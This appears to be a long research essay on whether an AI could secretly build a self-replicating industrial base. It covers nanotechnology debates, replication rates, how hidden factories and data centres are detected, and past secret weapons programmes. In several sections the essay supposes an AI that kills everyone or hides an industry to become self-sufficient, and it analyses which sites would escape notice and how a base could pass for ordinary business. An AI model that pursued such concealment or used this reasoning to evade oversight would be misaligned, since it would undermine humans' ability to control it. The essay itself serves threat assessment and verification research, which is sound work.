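Richard Smalley, a chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, thought gray goo was impossible. Freitas and Merkle quote him as saying in 2001 that "Self-replicating, mechanical nanobots are simply not possible in our world." He argued that a machine assembling things atom by atom would need a separate finger to control every atom near the reaction. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so he thought they would be too fat to fit, and that the atoms they carried would stick to them.

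Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. The argument then moved to chemistry in the exchange of letters published in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler's machines would hold whole reactive molecules in the right position and push them together. The atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours during the reaction and, as in an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a reaction in a living cell), would need no fingers.

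Smalley answered that enzymes work only in water, and that chemistry in water cannot make steel, copper or silicon crystals. If Drexler's machines worked without water, he would have to explain what chemistry they used. Drexler described a dry factory with conveyors and positioning arms. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and he thought very few reactions would work reliably this way.

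Smalley's claim about water is too strong. Chemists make diamond and semiconductor crystals from gases, and some enzymes work in other liquids. Drexler said in 2004 that he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim, according to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*. But Smalley was right to ask for a list of reactions, because Drexler had shown only that his machines broke no law of physics, not that anybody could build one.

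By then Drexler no longer saw a need for free-roaming replicators, as he explained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004). His letters to Smalley describe a desktop factory instead. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research project led by Freitas and Merkle, proposed one that would use natural gas or a similar feedstock. Its electricity and cooling would come from outside, so it would stop if someone unplugged it.

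Drexler says his factories could build more factories, so industry could grow very fast even without free-roaming replicators. At the energy use assumed above, a one-kilogram factory that copied itself in 1,000 seconds would give off 100 kilowatts of heat, as much as 40 electric kettles. Cooling and power would therefore soon limit how many factories could run.

### Diamond machines and the online debate

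The argument returned in 2023 because of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone, had described such an AI designing "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines made of diamond-like material that would spread through the air and strike everyone at once. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal (2023), a computational physicist who simulates materials at this scale, looked at how far anyone had got towards making them.

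The Nanofactory Collaboration had hoped to sell nanofactories by 2030. Nearly all its published work was theoretical. In one simulation, a tool was supposed to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and let go, but it pulled them off again four times out of five. In a later simulation by the project, the tool worked every time. The calculations also showed that two such tools would stick together if they met, which is a problem for a factory that needs huge numbers of them.

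Only one experimental team joined, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. It gave up on diamond after ten months because imaging individual atoms on a diamond surface is extremely hard, and without such an image nobody can tell whether the tool has worked. The team switched to silicon and managed to flip pairs of atoms back and forth by pushing them. titotal guesses that at the present rate of research a nanofactory is at least 60 years away, if anyone ever builds one.

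Capable AI could shorten this, although its experiments would still take time. It might also choose an easier material than diamond. The history shows how difficult the first step was for a small, poorly funded group, but it is weaker evidence of what a large effort with much better designers could achieve.

bhauth (2023), in *grey goo is unlikely*, makes a more general case that no tiny machine could do much better than a living cell. Without liquid inside, its parts would clump together, because small things stick to each other much more strongly for their size. Keeping a vacuum inside would take too much energy, since the machine must constantly let materials in. Metal parts would corrode. To control its reactions, it would need flexible molecules that change shape as they work, and at ordinary temperatures these shake too violently for a rigid arm to place anything accurately. A machine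 that solved all this with enzymes and water would be a cell with some useless arms attached.

These arguments are strongest against a machine that must live in the open and compete with bacteria for food. They are weaker against a sealed factory with clean feedstock and outside power, where maintaining a vacuum is worthwhile, as it already is in chip-making. One reader pointed out that dry machinery could make valuable products such as computers, while ordinary organisms provided the rapid growth. A weapon would not have to be more efficient than a cell if it did something that living things could not resist.

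### What exists in 2026

No one has publicly demonstrated a microscopic, non-biological machine that can build a copy of itself from simple materials. Researchers have demonstrated many of the parts and techniques such a machine might use. In 1990 IBM scientists arranged xenon atoms into the company's initials. Chemists have since made molecular motors, tiny "cars" that move about 300 nanometres an hour when an instrument drives them, and a molecular arm that picks up another molecule and puts it down elsewhere. Other researchers have folded DNA into boxes and simple robots, and have used one of these robots to attack tumours in mice.

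The engineered systems that come closest to self-replication use living material. In 2016 the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with only 473 genes, which doubles in about three hours in a rich laboratory broth. Its designers wrote the genome but had to put it into an existing cell. In 2021 American researchers reported clusters of frog cells that sweep loose cells into piles, some of which become new clusters. The experimenters supplied the loose cells, much as the Cornell team supplied finished cubes to its robot.

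### Bacteria as the working example

The fastest bacteria double in 15 to 20 minutes. One bacterium weighs about 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, so 100 doublings would produce more than 10¹⁵ kilograms, roughly the amount of carbon in all living things. At 20 minutes each, that takes 33 hours. Bacteria never get that far, because they soon run out of food.

They also grow this fast only at the right temperature and acidity, and on food they can digest. In large parts of the open ocean, a lack of iron limits the growth of microscopic algae even though they have plenty of water, sunlight and carbon dioxide. A machine that could digest wood, leather, leaves and soil equally well would need far more tools than a bacterium has, and would take longer to copy them all.

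Small organisms generally reproduce faster than large ones. Freitas and Merkle compared 126 species and nine real or proposed machines, and fitted the formula

τ = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

with τ in seconds and M in kilograms. Something 10,000 times heavier takes about ten times as long to copy itself. For the replicator in the two-hour calculation, the formula gives nearly 11 minutes, so the assumed 100 seconds is about six times faster than the trend. For a 100-tonne factory it gives ten years, whereas the NASA team aimed for one.

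The trend supports Forethought's claim that smaller machines could double much faster, but a machine that copied itself in a week would have to weigh only about a milligram, as much as a fruit fly. Freitas and Merkle think machines might eventually copy themselves 10 to 100 times faster than organisms of the same size, though they would give off more heat. They also warn that their own design for a microscopic assembler would be about a thousand times slower than the trend predicts.

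### Engineered organisms

A living cell already contains every tool it needs to make another cell. It works at ordinary temperatures with water, air, salts and a source of energy, so it has almost complete closure in a suitable environment. Somebody who altered an existing organism would start with that ability and would not need magnets, precision gears, a chip factory or a larger factory for each doubling. They would still need biological knowledge, a laboratory and a lot of testing, because nobody can yet reliably predict how an altered organism will behave outside the laboratory.

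This makes engineered organisms a more realistic danger than gray goo. bhauth calls worrying about gray goo a waste of time but considers artificial pathogens a major concern. Opinions differ more about mirror-image bacteria, whose molecules would be reversed copies of natural ones. In 2024 a group of prominent biologists urged colleagues not to create them, because immune systems might fail to recognise the bacteria. bhauth is not very worried about them but sees no good reason to make them.

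Organisms also face competing microbes, viruses and the immune defences of plants and animals, which a new kind of machine might not. Many engineered changes make an organism grow more slowly than its wild relatives, which then crowd it out. But natural epidemics show that these defences sometimes fail.

Although an organism can spread without industrial support, it cannot do the work of industry, so an AI that killed everyone with a disease would still have to be self-sufficient to survive.

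## What a hidden factory gives away

An AI would have to hide an industry to become self-sufficient in secret. No self-replicating factory exists, so nobody can measure how visible one would be. The best modern comparison is the large AI data centre, which analysts already track by satellite. Several research groups have also asked how one country could find data centres that another had not declared.

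*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five methods a government can use to check on another country without its permission: observing sites from above, monitoring electricity use, searching customs data, following large payments and encouraging insiders to report. Each method has gaps, so the paper recommends using several together.

### Electricity

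A utility knows its large customers because it has to build the lines and substations that supply them. A government can usually get this information from its own utilities, but for other countries it has to rely on published statistics, spies or measurements of the grid. Wasil and colleagues mention economists who compared China's electricity use with its official growth figures and suspected that the growth was exaggerated. A similar comparison could show that a region uses more power than its known homes and factories need, but only if the difference is large.

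Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI processors draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. They consider this too little to reveal a secret data centre, since about 500 data centres worldwide can draw more than 10 megawatts. Power use also becomes a weaker clue over time, because each year's chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the previous year's. After three years, the same computing needs about a quarter of the power.

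Heavy industry has no such trend, because the best steel and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy. The table uses the round figure given earlier, 100 million joules per kilogram, to show how much machinery a self-replicating base could have before construction alone drew 6 or 100 megawatts.

| Doubling time | Machinery at 6 megawatts | Machinery at 100 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
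| One year | 2,700 tonnes | 46,000 tonnes |
| One month | 230 tonnes | 3,800 tonnes |

A site with its own power station does not appear in the utility's records, but the station is visible. Ordinary solar panels in a sunny place would have to cover 2.5 square kilometres to supply an average of 100 megawatts. Grid records are less useful against governments, because some already run naval reactors that produce tens or hundreds of megawatts.

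### Heat

Nearly all the electricity a site uses turns into heat, which has to be removed or the machines will overheat. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates with a planned capacity of 100 megawatts on 100,000 square metres. At full load it would give off 1,000 watts per square metre day and night, about as much as the midday sun delivers.

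Putting such a plant underground hides the building, but rock is a poor conductor of heat. To push a heat flow q (in watts per square metre) through a layer of rock of thickness d, the plant must be hotter than the surface by

ΔT = q × d / k

where k is the conductivity of the rock, about 3 watts per metre per degree. With q at 1,000 and 50 metres of rock, ΔT is nearly 17,000°C. Some heat would spread sideways and downwards, but the answer would still be thousands of degrees, and the rock would melt first. The rock can't store the heat for long either, because warmth travels only about 6 metres into it in a year.

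Fans or pumps therefore have to bring the heat to the surface. If air leaves the plant 20°C warmer than it entered, removing 100 megawatts of heat takes about 4,100 cubic metres of air a second. At 10 metres per second, that airflow requires about 410 square metres of vents. Evaporative cooling would use about 3,600 tonnes of water a day. The plant releases as much heat as one in the open, but through a much smaller area.

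Satellites with thermal cameras can look for it. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, distinguishes details 3.5 metres across, so the vents would cover more than 30 pixels. Free images from the American Landsat satellites have thermal pixels about 100 metres wide. If one megawatt evenly warmed the ground within one of these pixels, that ground would be roughly 10°C warmer on a calm night, which Landsat would easily detect.

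Most of the heat goes into moving air, which is nearly transparent to infrared cameras, so they mainly record warm surfaces such as coolers and roofs. Clouds block the view, and a river or the sea dilutes the heat, so only the water near the outlet is noticeably warm. Wasil and colleagues call infrared imaging particularly promising because heat is hard to mask. FAS mentions it only as a subject for future research, so the case for it is based more on physics than on tests at data centres. Bakeries and glassworks are hot too, so an observer needs other evidence to tell what a hot building does.

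### Land and construction

Optical satellites, which take pictures much like ordinary photographs, are best at showing construction. An analyst can identify substations, generators and cooling fans in images with a resolution of 50 centimetres. Europe's free Sentinel-2 images have pixels 10 metres wide, and the Ajman site would fill about 1,000 of them.

FAS followed the Ajman site from May 2024, when an image showed two fenced construction yards and some white storage units. On 14 October, a day before the developer Khazna announced the project, Sentinel-2 showed the outline of the site and the beginnings of a road. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. FAS allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna also first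 promised a working site by the third quarter of 2025, then moved the first phase to December 2026.

The images therefore corrected the company's account of its progress. But nothing FAS describes in the May 2024 image would have shown an observer that the yards were for a data centre.

The second FAS study covers xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, which was already running with 200,000 AI processors. The analyst found three substations. The local utility had said that one would supply 150 megawatts, and she estimated the same for another that looked about the same size. The utility's later announcements matched her estimate. Researchers at Epoch AI counted the cooling equipment and estimated that the site used 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published figure was 300. An estimate this wide can distinguish a large data centre from a small one, but it can't show whether an owner has secretly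 added a third more chips.

Aerial photographs also revealed a violation at Memphis. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken in spring 2025 from a plane hired to check the site showed 35. After complaints, xAI removed the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

No image showed the processors or what they were computing. Once a site is finished, little changes outside except the cars in the car park. FAS also warns that satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because many look like warehouses and small ones may occupy existing buildings. In both studies, the analyst already knew where to look. Buying one set of images of all the Earth's land would cost more than $2 billion at $15 per square kilometre, the lowest price FAS gives, and people or software would then have to examine them.

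Underground sites are also most visible during construction. Digging a hall as large as Ajman and 10 metres high would produce a million cubic metres of rock, or about 90,000 lorry loads. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that observers who detect digging may not be able to tell a data centre from other underground works. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says that a large data centre on the seabed might be completely hidden while it ran, but that observers would be much more likely to notice its construction or maintenance.

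### Freight and emissions

A data centre receives most of its cargo once. If 100 megawatts can power about 83,000 H100s, the servers holding them weigh about 1,400 tonnes, or fewer than 50 lorry loads. The building materials weigh far more.

A self-replicating base needs material for as long as it grows. A 46,000-tonne base that doubles in a year must add another 46,000 tonnes of machinery. If it bought all the metal ready to use, it would need about four lorry deliveries a day, which would not be unusual for a factory. If it made everything from soil at the lunar factory's ratio of 45 kilograms per kilogram of machinery, it would need about two million tonnes a year, or 190 lorries a day. Digging on site would avoid the road traffic, but a pit 10 metres deep would grow by about eight hectares a year, which would be visible even in Sentinel-2 images. Neighbours, road authorities, ports and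 railways can notice heavy traffic, but they need a reason to ask about it.

Emissions come from burning fuel and from the chemistry of smelting. The Memphis turbines were easy to count, and people living nearby complained about the air. Europe's Sentinel-5P satellite maps sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide every day in pixels several kilometres wide. It can pick out large smelters and coal power stations, but not a small workshop in an industrial district. A data centre that runs on grid power emits very little on site apart from exhaust from its backup generators.

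Air measurements can narrow the search for a hidden source to a region. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical that damages the ozone layer, had risen when they should have been falling. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan later helped trace much of the rise, thousands of tonnes a year, to two provinces in eastern China. They could not identify individual factories, but investigators who visited the region found companies that admitted using the chemical.

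### Purchases of rare equipment

AI chips are easier to trace than buildings because few plants make them. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 and recommend tracking each chip from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that researchers can already use sales records to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. They could probably trace all but about a million. That remainder gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden data centre.

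A million missing chips would hardly restrict a hidden industrial base. By Binder's figures, they could direct about four million robots, or nearly 40,000 if each robot needed a hundred times as much computing.

Chip sales are also harder to follow than the small number of factories suggests. Allen's written testimony to the US House science committee cites reporters who interviewed members of eight separate smuggling networks in 2024. Each network showed evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls China's total computing power an unanswered question and estimates it by adding up every known channel of supply.

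Customs officers can look for a sudden rise in imports that no declared site explains, and banks can report unusual payments. The United States already checks the destinations of some of its defence exports before and after shipment. Such checks work best for goods with few sellers and few legitimate buyers. ASML, for example, knows where each of its EUV lithography machines goes. But thousands of firms buy lathes, furnaces and electric motors, so a purchase of a few hundred would attract little attention.

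### People who talk

Large projects need builders, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might tell someone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the use of spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible, and estimates that governments could start within a year. Paying whistleblowers may help. The American stock-market regulator gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result, and three people who reported Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' cash received $83 million.

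The more people know about a hidden factory, the more likely it is that one of them will reveal it. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others, 100 people have about a 90 per cent chance of keeping the secret for the year, while 5,000 people have less than a 1 per cent chance. The 1 in 1,000 figure is only an illustration, and fear or loyalty could make it much lower. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) likewise say in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

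*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), from the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI will make human sources more important because it will fill the information that other methods collect with noise and disinformation. The paper is about spying on secret projects that people still run. A base run by robots might have almost no insiders to recruit, which would remove one of the most useful sources of information. Drivers, suppliers, neighbours and utility staff would still see parts of it, but would be less likely than insiders to understand what they saw.

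### Which sites could go unnoticed

None of these papers gives a numerical probability of finding a hidden site. Their thresholds are in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same amount of computing.

| Size of AI site | Power with H100s | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6 megawatts | Power use probably too small to reveal it (Scher and Thiergart) |
| 10,000 | 12 megawatts | Observers cannot rule out a hidden site (*How to Catch a GPU*) |
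| 100,000 | 120 megawatts | Difficult to conceal, but observers still cannot rule it out with full confidence (*How to Catch a GPU*) |

Scher and Thiergart think a government that already had the chips could probably hide a site with 5,000 processors. Such small sites matter to them because developers may be able to train one large model across many of them. Twenty would have 100,000 processors in total, as many as a single large site that satellites would probably find.

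MIRI, a research institute that campaigns for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, is more confident. Its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* says a combination of methods would make it "highly unlikely" that such a network stayed secret. One of those methods is surprise inspections, which need an agreement that does not yet exist, so this conclusion does not apply today.

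Baker and colleagues also separate the search for hidden data centres from checks on declared ones. For both, they rely mainly on secure chips, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, and regard satellite images as a less robust supplement. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think a country can learn on its own, in broad terms, what another is investing in computing and power, but needs the other's cooperation to learn in detail what the computers do.

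Even the broad outline of an industrial base would be useful to inspectors, because new mines, smelters and robot factories are worrying in themselves if nobody can explain them. At a data centre, inspectors may also need to know which program the chips are running. A base with high closure also needs many kinds of plant. Suppose it has ten sites, each with a 90 per cent chance of going unnoticed. If these chances are independent, the chance that all ten go unnoticed is only about 35 per cent. They are probably not independent, because lorries, power lines and payments connect the sites, and anyone who finds one can follow these to the others.

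A base that made its own chips would be even easier to find, because it would also have to hide a chip factory and the plants that supply it. A base would therefore be much harder to find in its early stages, while it could still buy chips, than once it was self-sufficient.

On the other hand, nobody is looking for secret robot factories. The research on AI agreements assumes that governments are searching for data centres and can compare what they find with a list of declared ones. No such list exists for self-replicating machines, and the mines and metalworks they would need are common.

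### A visible plant with a hidden purpose

Neighbours often know that a project exists without knowing who is behind it or what it is for. Kainz (2025), in *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*, reviewed more than 30 data centre proposals in 14 states for NBC News. In most cases, local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies. A separate Virginia study, led by the sociologist Eric Bonds, found such agreements in 25 of 31 localities with existing or proposed data centres. Bonds thinks the true number is higher.

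In Mason County, Kentucky, a man offered a family $10 million for their 250-acre farm. He would not say who he was, which company he represented or what it planned to build. Five months later, local officials said a developer was considering the county for a data centre, but did not name the company. Records from the regional electricity supplier showed the project's size. A new customer had asked for 2.2 gigawatts by 2031, about the output of two large nuclear reactors.

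Other projects became public through leaks. Near Tucson, Arizona, county officials had signed an agreement about "Project Blue". Someone leaked the project to a local news outlet, and a county memo named Amazon Web Services as the company behind it. Residents then calculated that the project would use more energy than all the homes in Tucson, and the city council rejected it. In Farmington, Minnesota, planning went on for six months before residents learned the project was a data centre.

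These companies were legally hiding their plans from competitors. Some officials knew more than they could say, so a government could have demanded the facts. Still, ordinary commercial secrecy kept the public from learning the owner or purpose of very large projects for months, although the companies could not hide how much land and power they needed. An AI or a human group building a self-replicating base would benefit from the same habit of not asking who owns a project or what it is for. In its early years, such a base seems much more likely to pass for an ordinary business than to go unseen.

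Observers can test a plant's stated purpose by comparing what goes in with what comes out. An ordinary factory sells most of what it makes, while a base growing at its maximum rate keeps nearly all of it. The base's tax, customs and freight records would therefore show years of heavy purchases and very few sales. But legitimate projects can look like this at first, as TSMC's Arizona factory did while it was being built.

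## The record of secret weapons plants

Governments have been hiding large factories from one another since at least the 1940s, and their record gives a rough idea of how long such a secret can last. The table covers seven weapons programmes, with separate rows for plants that have different histories. Several of the plants enrich uranium, which means they raise its share of uranium-235, the form used in bombs. Most do this by spinning a uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. The third column gives the year when outsiders first understood what a plant was for, according to published sources. Intelligence agencies may sometimes have known earlier.

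| Plant or programme | Started | Outsiders knew | Size | Imports | How they found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, United States | 1942 | By 1943 (Soviet Union) | About 125,000 workers at the peak | Uranium ore from the Congo and Canada | Spies inside the project |
| Mittelwerk missile factory, Germany | 1943 | 1944 | Several thousand prisoners and German staff | Few | Prisoners of war and aerial photographs |
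| Soviet biological weapons | 1971 | 1989 | About 65,000 staff at 40–50 sites | Few | A senior defector |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | About 27,000 staff | Iron castings, machine tools, electronics | A defector and UN inspectors |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | About 2000 | 2002 | Halls for about 50,000 centrifuges | Designs and parts from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network | An exile group |
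| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | About 2006 | By 2009 | Halls for about 3,000 centrifuges | Some specialised materials | Western intelligence, by means still largely secret |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | 2001 | 2007 | One building, about 47 metres square | North Korean design and help | Photographs from a Syrian official's computer |
| Yongbyon, North Korea, first enrichment plant | 2009 | 2010 | About 2,000 centrifuges | Khan's designs, foreign materials | North Korea showed it to American visitors |
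| Kangson enrichment plant, North Korea | About 2002 | 2018 in public, earlier to American intelligence | One large hall | Probably the same | American intelligence, then independent analysts |
| Yongbyon, second enrichment plant | 2024 | 2025 | 120 by 45 metres | Unknown | Satellite images |

### Iraq's magnets

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the next year Iraq began secret work on uranium enrichment. Its main method, which other countries had given up, used a strong magnet to bend a beam of uranium ions. The lighter uranium-235 curves more sharply and lands in a separate collector. The Manhattan Project had used such machines, called calutrons, and Iraq started from the project's unclassified data. Davis and Kay, who had both taken part in the UN inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, call it a major intelligence error that nobody expected a country to use calutrons again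 (*Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, 1992).

Iraq also tried to avoid purchases that would attract attention, which was partly why it rejected another method, gaseous diffusion. Calutrons need vacuum parts, machine tools and electronics that any research laboratory can order. A finished calutron magnet weighed more than 50 tons. A European foundry cast the magnets' iron cores in a crude shape that did not reveal their purpose, and Iraqi workshops did the final machining.

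The main plant, at Tarmiya, 45 kilometres north of Baghdad, cost an estimated $2–3 billion. A Yugoslav firm constructed the buildings, and Iraq then used the same plans for a duplicate at Ash Sharqat. Tarmiya had its own 175-megawatt substation. Using the earlier round figure for embodied energy, that is enough power for about 80,000 tonnes of machinery to double in a year. The site had no rings of fences or anti-aircraft guns to mark it as important, because the whole area around it was a military exclusion zone.

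During the war, allied analysts noticed Tarmiya but thought it might be a centrifuge plant or missile factory. An American pilot diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out of it, which convinced the analysts that the building mattered. Bombers destroyed it, along with Ash Sharqat, whose buildings were identical to Tarmiya's.

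The allies still did not know what they had bombed when UN inspectors reached Tarmiya in May 1991. The inspectors saw that its layout and huge power supply would suit calutrons. During their visit, a man who said he had worked on the project as an electrical engineer fled Iraq, and his account made it much easier to work out the rest. In late June the inspectors photographed a convoy of about 100 lorries taking the magnet parts away, and Iraq soon declared the programme.

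The inspectors were already close to the answer, so a commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1991) may give this "chance defector" too much credit in arguing that the calutrons would have remained secret without him. But the inspectors were in the country only because Iraq had lost a war. Before the war, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, checked the reactors at Tuwaitha while Iraq developed calutrons elsewhere on the same site. Its inspections covered only the nuclear material that Iraq had declared.

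### A secret that 65,000 people kept

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, a year after its leaders secretly ordered a much larger programme to make them. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, counts 40 to 50 facilities with about 65,000 staff. The facilities relied mainly on domestic supplies, so there were few foreign orders to trace. Many also made drugs or veterinary products for sale, which gave their fermenters a legitimate use. Smithson notes that such plants look ordinary from the outside, and that even an inspector who gets in can struggle to tell peaceful work from military work.

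Most scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme began with what seemed to be ordinary research on viruses or bacteria. Those with a higher clearance were told that the work would help defend the country against American germ weapons, and only those with the highest clearance were told that it was for attack. At Vector, a virus institute with 4,200 staff, 30 people had that clearance, according to a book presentation at the University of Maryland (2013). Many others guessed, but the secret police watched them, and only a trusted handful could travel abroad. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that very few officers, even on the military's General Staff, knew of the programme in its first years. He adds that it was more secret than the nuclear programme because it was about to become illegal.

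An accident in April 1979 nearly exposed the Soviet biological weapons program. Workers at a military plant in Sverdlovsk failed to replace a filter, and anthrax spores drifted over the city, killing at least 68 people. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces how the news got out. A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt printed a brief report that October. American analysts then went back to satellite images from the spring, which they had held for months without noticing anything remarkable, and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the plant.

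The Soviet government blamed tainted meat for the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence, found this plausible and told the US Senate so in 1989. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Despite dozens of deaths in a large city, the cause remained in dispute for 13 years, until Russia's president admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Meselson's own team then confirmed a leak from a military plant, using autopsy slides, wind records and the places where the victims had been.

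Western governments suspected the Soviet Union of making biological weapons but badly underestimated the programme. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a report from the 1980s, says the United States had monitored it for decades. Historians quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* call American intelligence on it in the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value". In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's institutes, defected and described an effort ten times as large as American and British intelligence had thought, according to the Federation.

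The Soviet case also gives a rough figure for how often people talk. If the programme had been fully staffed throughout, its 65,000 people would have worked about 1.2 million person-years over 18 years. One high-level defector in that time is a rate of about one in a million per person per year, a thousandth of the rate assumed in the previous section. At that rate, 5,000 people would have a better than 99 per cent chance of keeping a secret for a year. The true rate was higher, because the staff grew over time and a few people passed on fragments, such as the doctors' accounts from Sverdlovsk. But the earlier assumption is still far too high for a police state.

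### North Korea's enrichment plants

North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009 and fitted out an enrichment plant at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, within about 18 months. Satellites had photographed the building, an old fuel plant with a new blue roof, but its purpose became public only when North Korea showed the centrifuges to visiting American scientists in November 2010.

Analysts spotted the next plant, at Yongbyon, much sooner. According to *North Korea may be expanding uranium enrichment, international atomic watchdog warns* (Cho, 2025), construction began in December 2024, and the IAEA and a project at an American think tank reported it in June 2025. Analysts misread it at first because the initial drilling looked like preparation for a radioactive waste store, according to KBS World's *Corea del Norte construye una nueva instalación nuclear en Yongbyon*. The building's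 purpose became clearer as it rose, because its size and design matched those of the plant at Kangson, near the capital.

The IAEA confirmed the new uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon by comparing satellite images taken during construction with photographs that North Korean state media published of Kim Jong Un's visit in June 2026. The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* reports that the building could hold up to 28 cascades, which are linked groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium. An annex at Kangson also seems to have started operating in January 2026.

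The most recent discovery was faster still. North Korea began another extension at Yongbyon in mid-September 2026 and finished the outside by late October, and the head of the IAEA announced it on 18 November. So analysts can now detect a new building within weeks at a site they photograph constantly. They are less sure what exists elsewhere. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) lists enrichment sites at Yongbyon, Kangson and Kusong. South Korea's unification minister spoke in 2025 of four plants, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026), though he may have been counting buildings rather than sites.

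### Iran's missing plant

The IAEA knows that Iran has a new enrichment plant at Isfahan but not exactly where it is. Iran told the agency about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the visit never took place. Diplomats suspect that the plant is in a network of tunnels (Weiss 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*). Satellite images show vehicles moving near the tunnels, but not whether the plant contains any nuclear material.

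The agency has also lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports the IAEA's estimate that Iran could make up to ten nuclear weapons from this uranium with further enrichment. The uranium would fit in one lorry, so it is far easier to hide than a factory.

Access has not improved since. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that nuclear sites were struck again in the war that began in February 2026, and that inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station. On 15 November an Iranian deputy foreign minister ruled out visits to the damaged sites until the war was over for good.

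The head of the IAEA said in October that the agency had identified no attempt to repair or rebuild any damaged plant since June 2025. This is useful evidence about Natanz and Fordow, where analysts know what to look for, but weak evidence about any new site. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly points out that the gap in inspections is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything.

### How the secrets came out

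Outsiders understood what was going on within about two years in half of the table's ten rows, and took between three and 18 years in the rest. The delays are longer if counted from the start of research. Iran, for example, had been working on centrifuges since 1985, 17 years before Natanz became known. An AI could do much of its design work on computers, so delays counted from the dates of the plants are the better guide to how long a robot industry could stay hidden.

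Human sources exposed most of these plants. Spies, defectors, prisoners or exiles were important in five rows of the table, and in a sixth, Al Kibar, Israeli agents reportedly copied the decisive photographs from an official's computer. North Korea itself revealed the first plant at Yongbyon. Satellite images provided the first evidence only for the second Yongbyon plant, at a site analysts were already watching. Governments have not published enough to show how Fordow and Kangson were first discovered.

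How well a project stayed secret also depended on who was looking. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project almost from the beginning, while Germany apparently never learned how far the project had got. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and guessed that the United States was working on a bomb.

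Defectors also tended to leave when the state guarding them was weak. At least three Iraqi officials with detailed knowledge of the nuclear programme fled after the 1991 war, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. Pasechnik left the Soviet Union two years before it collapsed, and the second senior defector from the Soviet biological weapons programme left the year after the collapse.

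Purchases alone did not give away any of the ten plants, though they often raised suspicion. Iraq imported 300 tons of aluminium tube and 240,000 magnet spacers for its centrifuges, and its suppliers raised no effective alarm. Purchases were more useful as evidence once inspectors could ask about them. Iraq's separate biological weapons programme had only about 500 staff. In 1988 it bought some 40 tons of growth media, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply, in the health ministry's name. UN inspectors later realised that Iraqi hospitals could have used only a small part of this. In 1995, 12 years after restarting the programme and four years after inspections began, Iraq admitted making the weapons.

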